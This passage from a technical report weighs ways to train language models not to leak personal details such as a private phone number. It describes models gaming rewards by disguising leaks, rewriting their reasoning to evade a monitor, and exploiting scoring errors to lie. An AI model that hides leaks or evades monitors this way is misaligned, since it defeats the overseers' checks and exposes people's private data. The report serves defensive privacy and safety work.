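
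A model's incentive to evade the penalty depends on the task score. In an ordinary request for help with a letter, a disguised phone number does not raise the score, so training gives the model little incentive to produce one. If a user asks for Marwick's home number and the graders reward answers that supply it, a disguised number gets the full reward. The developer should therefore make sure the task score does not favour answers that give out private details.

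Cundy and Gleave also found that models were more honest when training penalised them more heavily for moving away from an honest starting model. This would be less useful against memorisation, because the starting model has already memorised the phone numbers, and a strong penalty for moving away from it would help preserve them.

During training, the developer could use a language model to recognise disguised leaks that exact matching would miss. Srivastav and colleagues had a language model compare each answer with a list of restricted facts. The trained model leaked in 6.3% of test answers, compared with 18.0% when the reward used embeddings and 46.5% when the model had only written instructions. A language model can check an answer against a short list for each prompt, but it cannot compare every output with the whole training corpus. This method would therefore suit prompts taken from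 the training data, with the index used to check for other people's personal details.

Lan and colleagues scored only the final answer, so a model could write a restricted detail in its reasoning without being penalised. Some products show this reasoning to users. Penalising the reasoning is also risky. Cundy and Gleave cite work by Baker and colleagues in which models changed their written reasoning to avoid a monitor. A developer could instead search the reasoning for leaks, leave the result out of the reward, and remove any matches before the user sees them.

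### Live penalty, preference pairs or evaluation only

A developer can prepare pairs of outputs in advance and train the model to prefer one over the other, as in *ParaPO*, instead of calculating the penalty during training. For personal data, one output might contain Marwick's home number, and the other might suggest calling the Harrowgate Botanical Trust's main line instead. If the outputs are otherwise identical, the training concentrates on the leak rather than the whole answer. This also works when the model leaks in every output, since the developer writes the alternative. Before training, someone can review the pairs and remove any in which the number is a helpline, a correct guess or one the user supplied.

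The disadvantage of preference pairs is that they stay fixed while the model changes. If the model learns a new way to leak during training, no pair will discourage it. A live penalty applies to the model's current outputs, so it can be more effective. *GRASP* compared live training with an earlier method based on preference pairs. At each method's most private setting, the test model inferred 19.5% of attributes after live training and 24.4% after training on pairs, while the rewritten comments were about equally useful.

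Cundy and Gleave found that models trained on preference pairs lied in less than 25% of answers at realistic detection rates, even when live training with GRPO on the same labelled examples produced models that lied most of the time. A model in live training tries many outputs and learns which ones earn a high reward, including those that exploit scoring mistakes. Live training is therefore the better choice only if the lookup recognises nearly all leaks and rarely penalises legitimate answers.

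The third option is to use the index only for evaluation. The developer trains the model as usual and looks up a sample of its outputs before and after. Checking 100,000 outputs with one detected string each would take about 20 minutes on OLMoTrace's disks. A sample of that size is necessary because leaks are rare. If the leak rate fell from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, leaks in the sample would fall from about 100 to 50, which is too large a drop to be chance. With 10,000 outputs, they would fall from about ten to five, which could easily be chance.

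Once a developer has trained a model against the index, fewer matches no longer prove that the model leaks less. Srivastav and colleagues scored their tests differently from their training for this reason, and Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training. A developer could omit a random tenth of the personal details from the training index and search the model's outputs for them after training. If the model leaked those less often too, it would have learned something more general than a list of forbidden strings. But a model that had learned to disguise phone numbers would also disguise the omitted ones, so a person or language model would still have to read some of the outputs.

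It is best to start with evaluation, because it cannot teach the model to evade the search and may show that leaks are too rare to justify more training. If evaluation finds many leaks, training on reviewed preference pairs can target them with little risk. A live penalty makes sense only if leaks continue after that and tests with known details show that the lookup catches more than 90% of them.
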